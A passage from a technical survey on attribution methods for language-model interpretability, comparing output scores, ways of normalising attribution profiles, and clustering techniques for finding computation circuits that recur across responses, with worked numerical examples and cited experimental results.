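Raw probabilities depend even more on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but one of 20% to about 65%. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, describes uses for both measures. Logits reveal components that push an answer below the average, which is hard to see when its probability is already close to zero. Probabilities make it easier to compare models whose logits have different scales, and to separate a change in one answer from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

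The gradient formula is accurate only for small changes. *DeltaTrace* (2026) gives an exact version for the difference between two runs:

$$\Delta \log p_y = \Delta z_y - \frac{\sum_i m_i\, \Delta z_i}{\sum_i m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{r_i - q_i}{\log (r_i / q_i)}.$$

Here $q_i$ and $r_i$ are token $i$'s probabilities in the first and second run, and $m_i$ is a kind of average of them. Each token's weight is its $m_i$ divided by the sum over all tokens. The weights add up to one, so an equal rise in all logits cancels exactly. Suppose two tokens start at 0.5 each, and the first token's logit rises by 1.386, raising its probability to 0.8. Its weight is 0.661, and the formula gives 1.386 × (1 − 0.661) = 0.47, the true change in its log-probability. The gradient at the starting point would give an estimate of 0.69.

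### How much the score matters in practice

The choice of score can change how an explanation ranks prompt tokens. Nguyen's rankings for the logit and the log-probability differed from each other and from the ranking for the raw probability, with which they had correlations of 0.62 and 0.47.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in GPT-2 XL when it recalls facts about a named subject. The researchers patched the MLPs in windows of five layers and measured how strongly the effect of patching was concentrated on the subject's last token. When the altered prompt named a different subject, this measure was 4.33 using the probability and 1.22 using the logit difference. When they added random noise to the subject instead, it was 1.74 and 0.77. Using only probabilities would therefore make the last subject token seem much more important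 than the logit difference suggests.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate what activation patching would measure. For 128 neurons in a late layer of Pythia-410M, the relative error of this estimate was 38.9% for the logit difference and 40.9% for both the probability and the log-probability.

These results are compatible. The Pythia experiment made small changes to the activations and measured each estimate's error relative to the true effect on the same score. For small changes like these, the changes in probability and log-probability are nearly proportional, and the constant factor cancels out of the relative error. Nguyen's integrated gradients start from an all-zero input, and the probability can vary enormously between that input and the real one. The choice of score is therefore likely to matter more for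 methods that compare very different inputs.

### The model's own divisor

Every direct contribution is also divided by $\rho$, the frozen divisor from the model's final normalisation. Suppose a component's vector has a dot product of 6 with the output vector at two positions, and $\rho$ is 3 at the first and 6 at the second. The contributions are then 2 and 1. The component contributed half as much to the second logit because the rest of the stream was larger there, but its own output may be the same at both positions. Storing $\rho$ takes only two more bytes per token and lets us check this by multiplying each contribution by $\rho$.

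All the entries of a profile share the same divisor $\rho$, so dividing the profile by its own length or sum cancels $\rho$. If we average the raw profiles over several tokens, $\rho$ does affect the result, because tokens with a small $\rho$ get more weight.

Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models, including their 18-layer model, the length of the stream vector grows exponentially from the first layer to the last. One proposed explanation is that a layer can drown out old information, rather than delete it, by writing new information at a larger size.

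This growth makes early components look less important in a direct profile. Suppose the stream has length 10 at layer 5 and length 100 at the end. A vector of length 5 written at layer 5 is half as long as the stream it joins, but only a twentieth as long as the final stream. Dividing each contribution by the average size in its layer compensates for this, but the adjusted scores no longer show that late layers write more of the final logit directly.

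### Scaling within a profile

We can compare the pattern of contributions regardless of their overall size by dividing every contribution in a profile by the same number. The choice of number matters most when contributions nearly cancel, as 5 and −4.9 do.

| Divisor | Value | Scaled contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values | 9.9 | 0.505 and −0.495 |
| Euclidean length | 7.0 | 0.714 and −0.700 |
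| Signed sum | 0.1 | 50 and −49 |

Dividing by the signed sum makes the scaled contributions add up to 100% of the logit, but they become very large when the original contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 5 and −4.9, for example, become 50 and −49 times the logit. If the second contribution changes from −4.9 to −5.1, they become −50 and 51, so a change of 0.2 reverses both signs. At −5, the sum is zero and the scaled contributions are undefined. Chen and colleagues address the same problem by putting a floor on their divisor.

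A percentage of a logit also has no fixed meaning, because adding a constant to every logit changes the percentage without changing the prediction. Dividing by the signed sum is safer when that sum is a logit difference that stays well away from zero.

The absolute sum and the Euclidean length both avoid this instability, but they treat small entries differently. Suppose a profile has one contribution of 10 and a hundred of 0.1. The large contribution becomes 0.5 when divided by the absolute sum and 0.995 when divided by the Euclidean length, because squaring makes the small entries almost irrelevant. The Euclidean length is therefore a better choice if the small entries are mostly noise, and the absolute sum if their combined contribution matters.

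Cho and colleagues divide by the root mean square, which is the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries. They prefer it because it doesn't grow with the number of entries, and because dividing by it preserves zeros and relative sizes and lets the values be read as relative contributions. Dividing by the Euclidean length also preserves zeros and relative sizes, and it gives the same neighbours when the profiles have the same number of entries.

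They can still produce different clusters when the distance between profiles is only part of a larger sum. Cho and colleagues add the profile distance to a distance between the meanings of the answers. In their main tests, the attribution term ranged from about 7 to 19 and the meaning term from about 0.16 to 0.26, so equal weights do not give the two terms equal influence.

Another option is to divide by the largest entry. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) does this in a study of translation to scale input token scores to between 0 and 1. *ADAG* divides by the largest absolute score and converts the results to integers from −10 to 10, which it gives to a language model to describe. This makes the scores easy to read, but every scaled score depends on the largest entry. If the largest score is 10, for example, *ADAG* rounds a score of 0.4 to zero.

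### Scale before cutting

Scaling a profile after removing its small entries makes it look more concentrated than it was. For token B in the section on cutoffs, each entry of the top-10 profile was 0.5% of the absolute total. If we rescale those ten entries to add up to one, each becomes 10%, and the record doesn't show that most of the total is missing. It seems better to store the full profile's absolute sum or length before cutting, which takes a few bytes.

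Ferrando and Voita removed attention links below their threshold, then rescaled the rest. They noticed no significant difference when they skipped the rescaling. Their threshold may have removed little of the total in those runs, whereas keeping only a short top-$k$ list can remove most of it.

Scaled shares also depend on how finely we divide the model. Ferrando and Voita found that MLPs generally had higher importance than attention heads, which they expected because they split each attention layer into heads but left each MLP whole.

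### What we lose without the signs

Taking absolute values makes the profiles (3, −2) and (3, 2) identical, although the second component opposes the output in one and supports it in the other. Setting negative values to zero turns the first profile into (3, 0), and the opposing component disappears.

Whether it makes sense to normalise by absolute values depends on the purpose. Ameisen and colleagues do this when they decide which parts of an attribution graph to keep. They scale the absolute values of the edges into each node so that they add up to one, then follow these shares through all the paths to the output, where they weight each candidate token by its probability. Ignoring the sign makes sense here because a strong inhibitory edge is as worth keeping as a strong excitatory one. But two nodes with the same net input of 0.1 can have quite different shares. If one has inputs of 5 and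 −4.9, the shares are 0.505 and 0.495. If the other has a single input of 0.1, that input's share is 1.

Effects with opposite signs also cancel when we add them up over many examples. A strong connection that raises its target in some contexts and lowers it in others could then seem weak, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) computes both a signed and an unsigned total over a dataset. Keeping both totals takes little extra work, and a large gap between them shows that a component's effect depends on context.

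One experiment supports dropping negative scores. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) used attribution scores from CLIP models, which match images with text, to predict where people look in a scene while they listen to a sentence. It tested four ways of scaling the scores and checked for an effect before the sentence named the object.

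- With negative scores set to zero, the effect appeared in all four models.
- With all scores shifted by the same amount, it appeared in three.
- With a softmax over the scores, it appeared in two.
- With no scaling, it appeared in none.

The paper concludes that the negative scores were unreliable, or at least uninformative, for that task. This clearly shows that scaling can determine whether a result appears at all. But it is weak evidence about language models, where we may be looking for negative contributions, such as those from a component that makes a plausible wrong answer less likely.

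### Which profiles are neighbours

The choice of scaling can also change which profiles count as similar. Take a profile (4, 1), meaning that one component contributed 4 and another 1, and compare it with (3, 2) and (1.6, 0.4). The raw distances are

$$\sqrt{(4-3)^2 + (1-2)^2} = 1.41 \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{(4-1.6)^2 + (1-0.4)^2} = 2.47,$$

so (3, 2) is nearer. After we divide each profile by its Euclidean length, both (4, 1) and (1.6, 0.4) become (0.97, 0.24), while (3, 2) becomes (0.83, 0.55). The distance to (1.6, 0.4) is now zero, and the distance to (3, 2) is 0.34.

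The raw distance is useful for finding where components supplied similar amounts of the logit, while the scaled distance is useful for finding where the model used them in the same proportions, however strongly. To find a recurring computation, it is usually better to start with the scaled distance, because $\rho$ and the model's confidence can change the overall size of a profile without changing which components are involved.

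*ADAG* makes the scaled comparison with cosine similarity, which does not depend on length. Cho and colleagues scale first and then sum the absolute differences between entries, because squared differences would give too much weight to a few extreme ones.

Scaling by length also makes weak profiles look as definite as strong ones. A profile of (0.02, −0.01) becomes (0.89, −0.45), although it may be little more than rounding error. Keeping the original length as a separate number lets an analyst exclude such profiles, or find neighbours by proportion and then check whether they are also similar in size.

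### Components that are always large or often active

Scaling each profile separately doesn't remove a component that is large in every profile, like the constant first-layer component in the section on cutoffs. To remove it, we can compare each component with its own typical value.

Suppose a first-layer component contributes 8.0, 8.1 and 7.9 at three tokens, and a head contributes 0, 0.6 and 0. Subtracting each component's mean leaves

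- first-layer component: 0, 0.1, −0.1
- head: −0.2, 0.4, −0.2.

The constant has gone and the head's burst stands out. Standardising goes one step further and divides by each component's standard deviation, which gives

- first-layer component: 0, 1.22, −1.22
- head: −0.71, 1.41, −0.71.

The first-layer component's tiny fluctuations are now about as large as the head's burst, which shows that standardising can amplify noise. It is useful when every component's variation matters equally, but subtracting only the mean seems a safer default. Cho and colleagues do something similar when they compare clusters of answers, subtracting the average of the cluster centres to show what is distinctive about each cluster.

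Subtracting each component's mean attribution over a reference set removes any component whose attribution is constant, even if every prediction depends on it. The result also varies with the reference set, since a head that copies names would look constant if every prompt in the set required copying a name. With sparse profiles, the subtraction must come before the cutoff, because the cutoff leaves some components without a recorded value.

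Weighting by rarity is a related idea from text search, where a word that occurs in few documents counts for more. A common weight is $\ln(N/n)$ for an item that occurs in $n$ of $N$ documents. With 1,000 attribution profiles, a component that appears in 900 of them would get a weight of 0.11, and one that appears in 10 would get 4.6. No published method seems to use rarity weighting for attribution profiles.

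The nearest equivalent is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which traces connections between small pieces of a model's weights. It divides the total attribution between two pieces by the source's total causal importance over the dataset, and by the root mean square of the target's activation. Dividing by the source's importance gives something like an average per occurrence. Before the adjustment for the target, a source that is fully important on 1,000 tokens and supplies a total attribution of 200 scores 0.2, while one that is fully important on 10 tokens and supplies 20 scores 2. Dividing by the target's activation stops targets with large activations from dominating.

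Averaging over occurrences brings out rare but strong connections. It also makes their scores less reliable, since an average over 10 occurrences is noisier than one over 1,000. The scores also no longer show which connection mattered more over the whole dataset.

### Length and position

The remaining choices concern how to compare responses of different lengths. In *From Outcome to Representation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score components by how much they influence the outcome of a whole reasoning process. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, weights the gradient of each token's log-probability by how much better or worse than expected the response did, for example on whether its final answer was correct. It sums the result over the tokens, averages it over a set of questions, and ranks components by the signed average. Cho and colleagues also give each component one score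 per response, but they average over the tokens instead of summing.

Summing a component's contributions can make it look important just because the response was long, while averaging them can hide brief events in long responses. A head that contributes 0.1 at every token has a sum of 10 over 100 tokens and 100 over 1,000, but its average is 0.1 in both cases, so the average is the fairer comparison for steady behaviour like this. A head that contributes 5 at one token and nothing elsewhere has a sum of 5 in both responses, but its average falls from 0.05 in the short one to 0.005 in the long one.

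The result also depends on whether we scale profiles to unit length before or after averaging them. Suppose two tokens have the profiles (10, 0) and (0, 1). If we average first, we get (5, 0.5), which becomes (0.995, 0.10) after scaling. If we scale each profile first and then average, we get (0.5, 0.5). Cho and colleagues average first, which lets them read the result as an effect on the mean logit. Scaling first is better for finding which components were used at most of the tokens.

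Giving every position the same total removes any rise or fall in size along the sequence. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) shows why this can be necessary. It tested a small recurrent network whose correct output depended only on the 80th input, using a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that passes back 1.5 times the relevance it receives at each step. Over ten steps, this multiplies the total by about 58. Without normalisation, the scores became extremely large at the earliest inputs. With the total held constant, the 80th input correctly received the highest score.

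In that example, the attribution rule caused the growth. The decline in prompt attributions that Cho and colleagues measured along a response may instead reflect a real change in how directly the model used the prompt. Holding the total constant would remove that decline, so the unscaled size is worth plotting before normalising.

To compare timing across responses, we can divide each response into ten equal parts. Li and colleagues do this for learned features on mathematical reasoning and find that different features are most active at different stages. They use the features' activations, but the procedure would be the same for attribution scores.

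With ten bins, each bin holds 5 tokens of a 50-token response and 100 tokens of a 1,000-token response. This binning works well for stages that take up a similar proportion of every response, such as planning at the start and stating the answer at the end. It works badly for events at a fixed distance from the start, because token 20 falls in the fourth bin of the short response but the first bin of the long one.

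Bin size also changes the apparent height of a burst. If a head contributes 1 at each of five successive tokens, and those tokens fill one bin of the short response, that bin's average is 1. The same burst within one bin of the long response gives an average of 0.05. Storing each bin's maximum as well as its average would help. Fixed windows of around ten tokens are better for studying local changes.

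### What each choice removes

Researchers have tested the output score more than any of the later scaling steps. Direct comparisons of the other choices come from image-and-text models or a toy network, except for *ADAG*'s tests of how to combine similarities when clustering. A dash in the table means there seems to be no published example or direct comparison for attribution in language models or closely related networks.

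| Choice | What it removes | What it can hide | Reported use | Experimental comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit minus vocabulary mean | Equal rises in all logits | Whether the component affected plausible rivals or only unlikely tokens | Cho and colleagues | — |
| Difference between two logits | Effects shared by both tokens | Effects on every other token | *How to use and interpret activation patching* | *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*; *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
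| Log-probability | Equal rises in all logits | Contributions when the model is confident | *DeltaTrace*; Li and colleagues | Nguyen; *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
| Multiplying $\rho$ back in | Differences in the final stream's size | The actual share of the logit | — | — |
| Dividing by the absolute sum | Overall size | Weak profiles, and inputs that nearly cancel | Ameisen and colleagues | — |
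| Dividing by Euclidean length or root mean square | Overall size | Weak profiles, and many small contributions | Cho and colleagues | — |
| Dividing by the signed sum | Size of the logit | Near-cancellation, which produces huge shares | — | — |
| Setting negative scores to zero | Opposing contributions | Suppression of an output | Ferrando and Voita | *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, on CLIP |
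| Subtracting each component's mean | Constant contributions | Components that every prediction needs | Cho and colleagues, for cluster centres | — |
| Dividing by how often a source matters | Differences in frequency | Total influence over the dataset | *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | — |
| Averaging over tokens | Response length | Brief events in long responses | Cho and colleagues | — |
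| Equal total at every step | Growth or decline along the sequence | Real changes in size | *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* | The same paper, on a toy recurrent network |
| Bins of relative progress | Differences in length when comparing timing | Events at a fixed distance from the start or end | Li and colleagues, for activations | — |

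## Finding computation paths that recur across responses

Once profiles are on a common scale, we can look for computations that a model uses again and again. What counts as the same computation depends on how much we want to claim. Suppose components A, B and C make the largest contributions in two responses. In increasing order of strength, we could claim that:

- The same parts score highly. A, B and C are on both lists, so the lists overlap completely.
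- The same parts are linked in the same way. This fails if A feeds B and B feeds C in one response, while A and B each feed C directly in the other. The two graphs then share only one of three distinct links.
- The same parts act in the same order. This fails if A peaks early and C late in one response, and the other response reverses them.

Profiles are enough to check which components scored highly, but checking the links between them requires attribution graphs, and checking their order requires trajectories. For a single token, the links determine the order because information only moves up the layers, but this isn't true over a whole response. No published method seems to cluster responses by the order in which components act, so the evidence below mostly concerns components and links.

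### Measuring similarity and forming groups

Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two profiles $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\lVert a \rVert_2\, \lVert b \rVert_2}.$$

The profiles (3, 2) and (6, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a similarity of (9 − 4)/13 = 0.38. The Jaccard overlap of their top entries would be 1 in both cases, because it ignores size and sign.

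The overlap between two lists is hard to interpret without a baseline. Two lists of 20 components picked at random from 1,189 would have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.01. But if the same ten components appear on every list, perhaps because they act like a bias term, any two lists will have an overlap of at least 0.33. The higher baseline is probably more realistic, because Kervadec and colleagues found that random pairs of inputs share about half of their core components.

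To go from pairs to groups, the simplest method is k-means. It picks $k$ centres, assigns each profile to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Spectral clustering instead treats the responses as a network whose links are the similarities, and looks for groups with weak links between them. It uses the matrix

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2},$$

where $S$ holds the similarities and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. Suppose responses 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do responses 3 and 4, and every other pair has 0.1. If we leave out each response's similarity to itself, every row adds up to 1.1. The two smallest eigenvalues of $L$ are 0 and 0.36, and the next is 1.82. The eigenvector for 0.36 is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), so its signs separate the two pairs. With more groups, one takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues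 as new coordinates and runs k-means on those.

K-means works best when the members of a group lie near a common centre. Spectral clustering can also group a chain of responses in which each resembles the next, even if the first and last are quite different.

Both methods return $k$ groups even when the data contain none, so a common check is the silhouette score. If a response's average distance to its own group is $a$ and to the nearest other group is $b$, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Scores near 1 mean the groups are well separated, and scores near 0 mean they overlap.

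### One task, several computations

Researchers usually look for a circuit by averaging scores over all the examples of a task. If the model solves some examples in one way and the rest in another, the average mixes the two. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether researchers would notice this mixing. They used the name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and "entity binding", in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model must name the object in one of them.

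For each example, they used gradients to estimate how much cutting each edge (a connection from one component to another) would change the answer. They averaged these estimates over the examples, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer when all activations outside it are replaced with those from an altered prompt. A faithfulness of 0 means keeping the circuit does no better than replacing all the activations.

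In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then used an equal mix of examples from both tasks and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. It was therefore mostly a combination of the two circuits, which readers could not tell from its faithfulness scores.

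The same thing could happen within what people regard as one task. To test this, Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of the four tasks by changing the number of people or objects, the word order, the phrasing, or the kind of label, while keeping the problem the same. They used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 held-out prompts from a related variant. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

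| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Some of the one-way cases have a natural explanation. In Llama, for example, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but not vice versa. This makes sense if adding three numbers involves everything that adding two does, plus something more.

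The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence that a model solves one task in different ways. But a failed transfer could partly reflect a poor search for the circuit, since the entity-binding circuit above reached only 0.60 on its own task.

The overlap between circuits was a poor guide to whether they transferred. The median Jaccard overlap of their edges was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. All three are far above the roughly 0.03 expected from two random sets of 5% of the edges. Rai and colleagues also cite work in which several circuits with little overlap support the same task. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't establish whether two computations are the same.

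Entity binding also shows that the boundary between two computations can be gradual. Eight of the variants use prompts that list eight boxes and differ only in the position of the box being asked about. In Qwen, the circuits for neighbouring positions had overlaps of 0.60–0.76, and overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. The circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 at that position and 0.27 at the eighth. Spectral clustering might join all eight positions through their neighbours, while k-means would have to split them somewhere, and neither result is obviously right.

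### Grouping examples before averaging

The idea of clustering predictions by how a model makes them predates these experiments. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) proposed that what a model knows comes in discrete units called quanta, such as a remembered fact or a small algorithm. The paper's method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, clusters next-token predictions using the model's gradients. Many of the clusters shown in the paper correspond to a recognisable behaviour.

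If the hypothesis is right, one difficulty for clustering is that most predictions seem to need several quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens for Pythia models of different sizes. If a prediction depended on a single quantum, the loss should drop suddenly once a model was large enough to learn it. This happened for some tokens, but for most the loss improved at several sizes. Placing each response in exactly one cluster would then hide much of what the responses share.

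The other difficulty is that many quanta would be rare. Under the hypothesis, the chance that a prediction uses the $k$-th most common quantum is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ from how loss fell with model size, and found tentative evidence that the frequencies follow a matching power law. The hundredth quantum would then occur about 1/147 as often as the first. Even if all 500 responses in a sample used the most common quantum, only three or four would use the hundredth, which is too few to form a reliable cluster.

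*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied a similar idea to learned features. According to Cho and colleagues, it clusters dataset samples by the similarity of their causally important features to find recurring circuits.

Rai and colleagues use clustering to avoid mixing computations in the first place. Their procedure, DCD-Cluster, works on a set of examples without knowing which task or variant each one came from:

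1. Compute the edge scores for each example separately. This gives a list of about ten thousand numbers for GPT-2 small and about a million for Llama.
2. Apply a share rule, keeping the smallest set of edges that makes up 99% of the absolute total. Record a 1 for each edge in the set and a 0 for every other edge.
3. Reduce each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the examples vary most.
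4. Cluster the examples with k-means.
5. Average the original scores within each cluster and find one circuit per cluster.

They chose the number of clusters using the gap statistic, which compares how tightly the data cluster with how tightly data without any structure would. Step 2 discards the sign and size of every score, so the method can't distinguish two examples that use the same edges with opposite effects.

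When the examples came from different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method split a mixture of name sentences and sequences into seven clusters, four for names and three for sequences. Circuits from the name clusters had high faithfulness on name sentences and close to zero on almost all sequences, and circuits from the sequence clusters did the reverse. As a control, Rai and colleagues split the same examples into seven random groups. The circuits from these groups were about equally faithful on all the examples, so splitting the data doesn't by itself produce the separation.

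The clusters within the name task were harder to interpret. Two consisted mainly of sentences that use labels such as "Person X" instead of names, but only one of the two resulting circuits was most faithful on such sentences.

The separation was also weaker when all the examples came from one task. For the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, DCD-Cluster put 100% of the name examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% expected from random assignment. The circuits divided clearly for four of these pairs and less clearly for a fifth, compared with two pairs for random splits. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters weren't consistently more structured than random ones.

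In the within-task experiments, Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the gap statistic produced too many clusters. An analyst starting with unlabelled responses wouldn't know that number. DCD-Cluster therefore seems useful for suggesting where a model might be using different computations, which is how they present it, but it reliably detects only large differences.

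### Same meaning, different attributions

A harder case is two answers to the same question that mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 distinct answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. Each answer has an averaged attribution vector, as described earlier, and a second vector from a text-embedding model that represents its meaning. They look for the grouping that minimises

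$$H(C) + \beta\,\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}\big].$$

The two $D$ terms measure how far the answers lie from the centres of their clusters, with more weight on answers that are more probable under the model. $H(C)$ is the entropy of the cluster sizes and penalises using more clusters. A larger $\beta$ favours more clusters, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and attribution.

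The algorithm starts with a single cluster. It assigns answers to clusters, recomputes the centres, and splits or removes a cluster when doing so lowers the total. It repeats these steps until the total stops falling. Splitting a single cluster into equal halves raises $H(C)$ by ln 2, or 0.69, so the split lowers the total only if it reduces the weighted distances by more than that.

At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the joint method had a combined distance of 4.66, compared with 21.10 for k-means on meaning alone and 14.83 for k-means on attribution alone. The number of k-means clusters was chosen to make $H(C)$ similar. Across all settings, the joint method had the lowest combined distance in 94% of comparisons.

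This comparison probably overstates the benefit of combining the two views. The joint clusters were much tighter in attribution than those from k-means on attribution alone (9.15 versus 29.48), even though the joint method also had to fit meaning. This is probably because the test adds up absolute distances. The joint method minimises these by placing its centres at the median, while k-means minimises squared distances from the mean. For the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the absolute distances add up to 10 from the median (0) and 16 from the mean (2). In a further test on Gemma3-4B, k-means on attribution alone had the lower combined distance in four of nine settings.

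Comparing the two k-means baselines avoids this problem. At the same setting, clusters based on meaning had an attribution distance of 42.07, compared with 29.48 for clusters based on attribution. Answers with similar meanings can therefore have quite different attribution vectors.

To test whether the vectors identify features that affect the answers, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer in each cluster and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They scaled the activations of these features in the prompt. A strength of −1 sets features that had supported the answer to zero and doubles those that had opposed it, while a strength of +1 does the reverse. They measured how this changed the average logits of ten answers from the cluster, relative to the vocabulary mean. If the cluster shares a computation, stronger steering should produce a larger change in the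 expected direction.

| Source of the features | Correlation between strength and logit change | Change at −1 | Change at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central answer of a joint cluster | 0.20 to 0.35 | −1.80 | +0.63 |
| Random answer from the same cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 | −1.13 | +0.20 |
| Central answer of a cluster based on meaning alone | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.51 |

(The correlations cover nine settings, and the changes are for $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.)

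The effects were modest but in the expected direction. Features from the meaning-only clusters had no consistent effect, which suggests that an answer's meaning is a poor guide to the features behind it. Similar wording may explain part of the result, since features that raise the logits of one answer tend to raise those of any answer worded like it. The reported scores also cover only the target cluster, so we can't tell whether steering favoured that cluster over the others.

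The results didn't hold up equally well elsewhere. On 209 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the correlations for Qwen3-4B were 0.31–0.52, but a random answer from the cluster did just as well as the central one. For Qwen3-8B, the model in the main experiment, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.08. Steering at full strength in the direction that should have lowered the logits raised them by about 4 to 5. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this result is less decisive than their clustering results.

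Cho and colleagues came closer to studying the order of a computation in a test of Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics problems. They clustered possible versions of a later reasoning step and steered features from an earlier one. The average correlation was 0.13. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.64 when the features came from the first step, but was mostly close to zero when they came from any other. The test shows which earlier steps affect a later one in the same solution, but doesn't show whether the same sequence recurs in other solutions.

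### Different words, shared neurons

Two responses can also share a computation but end in different words. In the sequence completion results, for example, every circuit worked on every variant, even though the sequences and their answers differed.

*ADAG* clusters neurons instead of responses. If the same group of neurons plays the same role on many prompts, the computation recurs across those prompts even if the outputs differ. The paper defines an attribution profile for each neuron, which records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the five highest logits.

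The input part covers the whole prompt because nearby words often aren't enough to account for a neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for MLP neuron activations only in the first three layers.

The clustering method compares two neurons on each prompt by computing one cosine similarity for their inputs and another for their outputs. It sets negative similarities to zero and takes the harmonic mean, which is high only when both similarities are high. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. Comparing both matters because neurons that respond to the same words sometimes push the output in opposite directions.

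The final similarity between two neurons is the average over the prompts on which both passed the attribution cutoff. Spectral clustering then uses these similarities to group the neurons. A pair that passes the cutoff together on one prompt can get the same score as a pair that does so on fifty, so measuring recurrence also requires storing the number of shared prompts.

The test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output. With simpler methods that joined the two parts of the profile into one list, 10–23% of pairs did. The clusters were not sharply separated, though. Their average silhouette score was only 0.19, and it was 0.07 with 16 clusters. Another version of spectral clustering reached 0.27 with 64 clusters, but its clusters varied much more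 in size and 5% of their pairs had opposite effects.

Turning off clusters gives stronger evidence that some of them recur. For the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting one cluster of neurons to zero made it answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had completed the step from city to state but not from state to capital. On a question whose answer is "Sacramento", turning off the same cluster raised the probability of "California" to 87.1%. Most of the other clusters, when turned off, left the probability of the correct capital above 90% on both questions.

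On a question about a city in Georgia, turning off the cluster gave "Georgia" a probability of 96.5%. This is weaker evidence, because the model also favored "Georgia" when the researchers turned off almost any other cluster. But in those cases "Georgia" typically had a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%, so turning off this cluster again shifted the model toward naming the state.

Other clusters were specific to one topic. Turning off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The model's answer thus drew both on neurons that help produce state capitals in general and on neurons that concern Texas. Clustering neurons makes it possible to group these questions by their shared step and also separate them by state, whereas a method that assigns each whole response to one cluster can do only one of these.

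These experiments show shared parts and, on a few prompts, a shared effect, but they don't show that the neurons in a cluster always interact in the same way. When the researchers turned off whole clusters, they didn't compare the results with turning off random groups of equally influential neurons, so it isn't clear how much the exact grouping matters.

### Mechanism, topic or token?

Clusters of attribution profiles may reflect the content of the responses rather than the computation that produced them.

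As with trajectories, contributions depend on the predicted token, so two profiles can differ a lot even if every head added the same vector in both responses. Two responses that predict the same common token tend to have similar profiles, because many of the same components write in that token's direction.

Clusters can strongly follow the surface of the text. Cho and colleagues clustered 500 answers to a question about who sang a particular song. The coarsest setting produced three clusters: solo artists with the song title in bold, groups with some added description, and plain song titles. The artists' names varied widely within each cluster. The model may well use different computations for different styles of answer, but these clusters wouldn't show an analyst how it recalled the artist. At finer settings, some clusters separated types of artist, such as supergroups and other bands.

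In the experiments with mixed tasks, clusters may reflect topic rather than computation. Counting words would also separate addition problems from sentences about names, so clusters that contain only one task are weak evidence on their own. The evidence that the tasks use different computations is that each task's circuit fails on the other task's examples.

Several controls can help to tell these explanations apart.

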